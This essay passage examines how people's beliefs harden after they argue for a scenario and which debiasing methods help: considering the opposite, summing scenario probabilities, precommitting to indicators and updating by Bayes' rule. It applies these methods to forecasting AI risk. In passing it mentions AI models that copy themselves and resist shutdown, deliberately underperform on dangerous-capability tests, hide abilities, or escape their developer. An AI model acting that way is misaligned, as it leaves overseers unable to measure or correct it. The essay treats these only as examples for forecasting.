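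None of these participants received new evidence after they had explained something, so the experiments tested whether positions shift, not whether they harden. Anderson (1982), in *Inoculation and counterexplanation debiasing techniques in the perseverance of social theories*, came a little closer to testing hardening. He asked some people to explain both possible relationships between risk-taking and firefighting before they saw any cases, and others to explain the opposite relationship after seeing them. Hirt and Markman report that both methods reduced bias. A careful person would likewise work through both sides of an AI scenario in advance. But Anderson's participants, unlike Ruth, had no view to defend when they saw the cases.

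### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, studied how people judge new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They told some participants to consider the opposite possibility and gave others materials that made that possibility more obvious. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, presumably because most people think they are already being fair and so have no reason to do anything differently.

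In the experiment on social issues, participants considered the opposite by asking themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had reached the other conclusion. Omar could try this with the report of a self-copying model, which he dismissed because the testers had told the model to keep running no matter what. He could ask himself whether he would have been reassured if the model had received the same instruction and accepted shutdown anyway. If so, he has to treat the actual result as at least slightly worrying.

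Expecting to have their judgments checked can also motivate people to assess evidence more fairly. Hirt and Markman describe a 1995 experiment by Schuette and Fazio in which people who expected a comparison with expert judgments and a later discussion of their reasons rated the evidence without the usual bias toward their own side. But Guess and Coppock found that people can rate evidence very unfairly and still update their views normally in response to it, so a technique that makes ratings fairer may improve updating less. Later tests of such techniques have also given inconsistent results.

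People have heard this advice for centuries and mostly don't follow it. *Selective hypothesis testing* (Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues, 1998) suggests that this is partly because checking one possibility at a time is quick and often works. Someone who wonders whether the Chicago Bulls will win the basketball championship can compare them with her idea of a champion and never think about the other teams. This method fails when another team matches that idea just as well. Ruth makes the same mistake if she notices that a deceptive model is what she would expect before a catastrophe, but doesn't ask how often such models would appear if no catastrophe were coming.

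### When every scenario becomes more likely

Imagining alternatives can also make people's forecasts less accurate. Consultants run scenario exercises in which managers or officials picture several very different futures in detail, so that none comes as a complete surprise. Philip Tetlock tried this on political experts, asking them to imagine how Canada might break up and what might happen to the Japanese economy. Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open* reports that the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts had also raised their estimates for events that didn't happen, which made them less accurate.

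Tetlock calls experts who draw on many ideas "foxes" and experts who explain most things with one big theory "hedgehogs". Foxes usually forecast better, but foxes working through scenarios in their own specialty inflated their estimates most. Hedgehogs dismissed the odder scenarios, which helped them in this case. In the baseball experiment, by contrast, fans who knew more about the game were less affected by explaining a hypothetical Expos win. One guess is that knowledge protects people who write a single explanation, but gives them more material for persuading themselves in a long exercise.

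Sanbonmatsu and colleagues describe a possible cause of the inflation. When people examine one possibility, they spell out the different ways it could come true but leave the alternatives lumped together, so the support for that possibility looks larger. If they do this for each possibility in turn, every estimate goes up.

Hirt and Markman's experiments weren't designed to detect this. The firefighter and football ratings used a single scale, on which believing more in one outcome meant believing less in its opposite, and the baseball fans gave a probability only for the Expos. There may have been some inflation even in the control group. Fans in that group gave the Expos 46% and, on average, ranked the Phillies slightly higher. If they had also given the Phillies 46%, only 8% would have been left for the other five teams.

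A simple check is to list outcomes that exclude one another and cover every case, then add up the probabilities. Suppose Ruth writes a scenario for each of four futures:

| Outcome by 2100 | Before writing | After writing | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe | 20% | 35% | 25% |
| People willingly hand over to AI successors | 15% | 25% | 18% |
| AI stays a tool | 45% | 50% | 36% |
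| AI progress stalls for good | 20% | 30% | 21% |
| Total | 100% | 140% | 100% |

Her estimates add up to 140%, so she knows something has gone wrong. Dividing each one by 1.4 brings the total to 100%, but it leaves catastrophe at 25%, five points above where it started, because that estimate grew more than the others. Checking the total doesn't reveal this uneven growth. Unless she found a new reason while writing, she should go back to 20%.

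Forecasters can learn the habit quickly. In a later forecasting project, Tetlock and his colleagues gave participants less than an hour of training a year. In *Better forecasting*, Collins writes that one version covered scenarios and taught people that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. He calls the program a rare case in which training people to overcome their biases improved their decisions. But the program also taught several other things, so we can't tell from the gains how much the addition check helps by itself.

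### Committing to an answer or to a way of judging

Forecasters who want to learn from their mistakes have to write their estimates down. But Falk and Zimmermann found that writing down an estimate made people use later information less. If nothing could offset this effect, forecasters would have to choose between keeping good records and staying open to evidence.

Other experiments suggest that making a prediction before seeing the result may help people update their beliefs. Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, asked people how well they expected to do on a hard anagram task. Some answered before the task, and others reported their prediction only after finishing it. The predictions made beforehand were further from actual performance, and the people who made them changed their view of their own verbal ability more. Ebersole attributed this to the larger gap between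 prediction and result, and found no sign that it came from people misremembering how they had first rated their ability. People who report a prediction afterward tend to place it near what happened, so the result surprises them less and they learn less from it.

His last experiment is the most relevant to hardening. Participants committed to an evaluation of new scientific studies before they knew the results. Their initial beliefs then no longer predicted how good they thought the studies were, and they updated their beliefs more.

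*The Effect of Prediction Error on Belief Update Across the Political Spectrum* (Vlasceanu, Morais and Coman, 2021) found something similar with political facts. In two experiments, with 704 and 1,073 Americans, some people predicted a piece of evidence before seeing it and others just saw it. The further off a prediction was, the more the person's belief changed, and people who were badly wrong changed their beliefs more than people who hadn't predicted anything. This held for both Democrats and Republicans. But people couldn't be randomly assigned to be badly wrong, and those who were may have known less about the subject and so had more reason to change their beliefs.

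Committing in advance doesn't always help. In *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, Blank, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether scientists who preregister a study, recording their predictions and planned analysis before seeing the data, are less likely to feel afterwards that they knew the answer all along. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports that among 351 scientists presenting posters at conferences, preregistration was unrelated to how expected the results seemed (a correlation of −0.01). The scientists chose whether to preregister, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A preregistration also usually specifies how a scientist will analyze the data, not how far she will change her mind, so this null result counts more against the claim about hindsight than against Ebersole's last experiment.

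The pea guessers committed themselves to an answer, so anyone who wanted to be consistent would defend it. Ebersole's participants committed themselves to a prediction or a judgment about the evidence, and had to accept the evidence to stay consistent. That would explain why writing things down hurt the pea guessers and helped Ebersole's participants.

This is still only an inference, because the experiments also used different comparison groups. Falk and Zimmermann compared people who had stated an estimate with people who hadn't. Ebersole's participants seem to have rated their verbal ability at the start whether or not they then made a prediction. So stating a belief might make people less responsive to evidence, and predicting the evidence might restore some of that responsiveness. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to write down an estimate, a rule for judging the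 evidence, both or neither, and then show everyone the same finding.

People also break their commitments. Tetlock had political experts say in advance how likely various events were if their own view was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. He used their answers to calculate how far each expert should change their view once the outcome was known. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that surprised foxes moved about 59% as far as they should have, and surprised hedgehogs only 19%. In some exercises the hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction.

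Research psychologists did better when other laboratories repeated well-known experiments. In *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021), 1,096 psychologists estimated the size of various effects before the new results came in. An article on the project by McDiarmid, Alexa Tullett and colleagues, published the same year, reports that the psychologists then revised their estimates about as much as they had predicted, but less than Bayes' rule required if they trusted the results. It reports no evidence that those with a personal stake in an effect revised their estimates less. Unlike replications, however, AI findings rarely give a clear number for a specific claim.

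### A worked example

To commit herself in this way, Ruth needs an indicator, an event that should be more common if her claim is true than if it is false. A crux can serve as one. Suppose she picks the following: before the end of 2027, two independent groups will report that a newly released model deliberately did badly on a test of its dangerous abilities. She gives this a 60% chance if the world is heading for an AI catastrophe and a 30% chance if it isn't. Starting from 20%, Bayes' rule gives her both answers in advance:

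- If the indicator appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. Her odds go from 0.25 to 0.5, and her estimate rises to 33%.
- If it doesn't appear, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57. Her odds fall to about 0.14, and her estimate drops to 12.5%.

The absence of the indicator is also evidence, though weaker than its presence. People easily overlook an absence because it never makes the news, so Ruth should put the deadline in her calendar.

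She can also check that her answers are consistent. By her own figures, the chance that the indicator appears is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 36%. Her average future estimate is then 0.36 × 33.3% + 0.64 × 12.5%, or 20%, which matches her current estimate. If she had said that her estimate would rise to 33% if the indicator appeared and stay at 20% otherwise, the average would be about 25%. She would then be expecting to become more worried on average, which is inconsistent with an estimate of 20% now.

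Written figures like these also make it easier to see hardening in one person, without a comparison group. If the indicator appears and Ruth moves only to 26%, her sensitivity is about 0.49 by her own figures.

This method can't detect hardening that happened before someone wrote down their estimates. If Omar gives the same indicator a 31% chance in a world heading for catastrophe and a 30% chance otherwise, his likelihood ratio is 1.03, so he can ignore the result without contradicting what he wrote. He may be right that the indicator means little. Comparing his figures with those of people who know the subject about as well but haven't spent a month arguing about it would help to judge that.

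An unforeseen problem can also make an indicator unreliable. The two groups might have used the same faulty test, in which case Ruth would be wrong to double her odds. But if she can cancel the update whenever she finds a fault, she will look for faults only when she dislikes the result. She could ask a colleague who hasn't seen the result to decide whether the tests were sound, an idea borrowed from Ebersole's last experiment.

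After each indicator, she should carry her updated odds forward to the next instead of starting again from 20%. Otherwise she will lose a dozen small updates, as the readers of the murder case may have done. If some indicators tend to appear together, she should give them less combined weight than she would get by multiplying their separate ratios.

### Working on a theory without believing it

All this assumes that Ruth wants to argue only for what she believes, but researchers often have to develop ideas they doubt. The philosopher Will Fleisher describes an attitude suited to this in his 2018 article "Rational Endorsement". Researchers who endorse a theory, in his sense, defend it, reason from it and let it guide their research to help inquiry go well, but they don't have to believe it.

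Fleisher thinks researchers need such an attitude because equally capable colleagues so often disagree with them. If many philosophers as good as you reject your theory, it's hard to see how you could be entitled to believe it. Yet the field would suffer if everyone gave up on every disputed theory. There can also be good reasons to endorse an idea that don't make it more probable, such as that few people are working on it or that it would be easy to test.

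Ruth could therefore spend three years designing tests on the assumption that AI models hide dangerous abilities, and argue for that assumption at conferences, while thinking it only 30% likely. If a minister asks her how likely it is, she should say 30%.

The evidence on whether people can keep a role separate from their beliefs is only partly encouraging. Defending a theory and reasoning from it are both forms of rehearsal. The tournament debaters knew their sides were assigned at random, yet their factual beliefs still shifted toward those sides. The typical shift was only a few percentage points, so they mostly kept role and belief apart. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's argument that people believe a statement in the act of understanding it and can reject it only afterward. If Gilbert is right, treating a theory as a mere assumption takes continuing effort.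 Nobody has tracked the private estimates of researchers who endorsed a theory for years.

The distinction might still help with hardening, because it makes changing one's mind easier. If Ruth has always said that she gives her assumption a 30% chance of being true, she can lower that to 15% after a reassuring result and keep her project, her grant and her reputation. Someone who has told everyone that models certainly hide their abilities has more to lose by changing position. But endorsement could become an excuse for never stopping, so Ruth should also decide early how low her estimate would have to fall before she moved on to other work.

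### Researchers, policymakers and forecasters

A researcher who writes scenarios should explain a believable rival outcome before the relevant results come in. Students and baseball fans became less one-sided when they explained a second outcome. AI researchers might too, and might then respond better to contrary findings, but the first claim is an inference and the second is a further one. She can also judge a new study's method before looking at its result, perhaps by having a colleague send her only the methods section. This approach has more direct support from Ebersole, though not with studies of AI. Some journals already accept or reject articles based on the planned method, before researchers collect any data.

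A researcher shouldn't expect too much from preregistration alone. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz (2026) argues that preregistration makes it harder to bury disappointing results or to try analyses until one gives the desired result, but leaves scientists' incentives unchanged. A researcher who wants to protect her view of AI can still choose to register only predictions that don't threaten it.

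Policymakers more often come across AI scenarios in exercises designed by others, such as a morning spent responding to a model that has escaped its developer. Organizers should ask participants for probabilities on a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes before and after the exercise, and show them their totals. Tetlock's results are a good reason to worry that the exercise will inflate those probabilities, but whether seeing the totals would correct this is untested.

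Training has better support. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues studied most of the national risk analysts in one European country and a matched group of master's students. A single training session reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already thinks. This is the most directly applicable result for governments, because these analysts do much the same job as officials who assess AI risk. The study doesn't show that the analysts will revise a forecast properly when new evidence arrives two years later.

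People who expect to justify their views seem to think more flexibly only if they haven't yet taken a position, so a committee should tell its advisers, before they publish an estimate, that it will question them. This advice is an inference from experiments on political opinions.

Officials can also avoid some disputes about probability. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 5%, it is worth taking at 12.5% and at 33%, and nobody needs to defend either number in public. For measures that do depend on the evidence, Holden Karnofsky, who has long worked on AI risk, argued in 2024 for if-then commitments, in which a company or government names an ability that an AI system might develop and the safeguards it will require in that case. This turns Ruth's indicator into a policy. A government that ignored a trigger it had announced would look inconsistent, so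 its wish to be consistent should make it more likely to respond. But it can also quietly rewrite the trigger as the evidence approaches it, and nobody knows how often governments would do so.

Forecasters should record more than a number for each estimate. They can note two or three indicators and how probable each would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Before opening a report, they can also write down what they expect it to say, which takes a minute and resembles what Vlasceanu and colleagues tested. Forecasters may feel almost as committed to private notes as to public ones, given how firmly people stuck to judgments they had written on sheets they were about to throw away.

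For public disputes, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) proposes that rival schools of thought negotiate reputational bets, with scorecards that reward people for honoring them. The foxes and hedgehogs who changed their minds less than their own figures required presumably lost little by it. Scorecards might change that, but so far they are only a proposal.

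### What caution costs

These practices take time. Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration spent hours making estimates about cruxes, and most people won't do that for every opinion they hold. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues are right that considering one possibility at a time is often good enough, so it makes sense to save the effort for views that affect what a person works on or what a government does.

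Waiting for the evidence before arguing about AI outcomes is risky, because people have to know what to look for. Testers check whether models can copy themselves and avoid shutdown largely because earlier writers had thought about what a dangerous system would try to do. Officials who haven't considered a loss of control beforehand will also have no time to think it through if one happens.

The physicist Leo Szilard prepared for a hypothetical for years and still changed his mind when the evidence changed. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, more than five years before anyone discovered fission, then patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He spent years looking for an element that would work. In December 1938, after further failures, he wrote to the Admiralty that there seemed to be no point in maintaining the patent any longer.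 A few weeks later he heard about the fission of uranium, told the Admiralty to disregard his letter, and began urging other physicists to keep their results from Germany. He had lost confidence in the idea as experiments failed and regained it when fission was discovered. Because he had already worked out the consequences of a chain reaction, he saw at once what fission might mean. Szilard is only one case, however, and historians write less about people who spent years on ideas that failed.

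A field may also need some stubborn people. Philip Kitcher pointed out in 1990 that if every scientist works on the theory that currently looks best, nobody develops the alternatives, and one of those may be true. "The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity" (Kevin Zollman, 2010) explores this with a computer model. The simulated scientists choose between two methods, one of which is slightly better. Each has beliefs in the form of beta distributions, uses whichever method seems better and shares the results. When all of them see everyone's results, a run of unlucky results can lead the whole group to abandon the better method, and after that nobody produces the data that would show it is better.

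Zollman found that firmer starting beliefs, like the auditor's Beta(20, 80), could prevent this by keeping both methods in use for longer. But if the scientists also shared few results, they disagreed indefinitely about which method was better. In his historical example, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers after a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea in the 1980s.

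So hardening, which acts like extra past data, could sometimes benefit a field even while it makes a person's own estimates worse. The model has only two methods and no politics, so we can't use it to estimate how many stubborn people AI research needs. But in the model, firm beliefs help only because they keep people working on both methods. A researcher who endorses a theory in Fleisher's sense could keep working on it without firmly believing it, and still give an honest estimate to anyone who has to decide what to do about AI.
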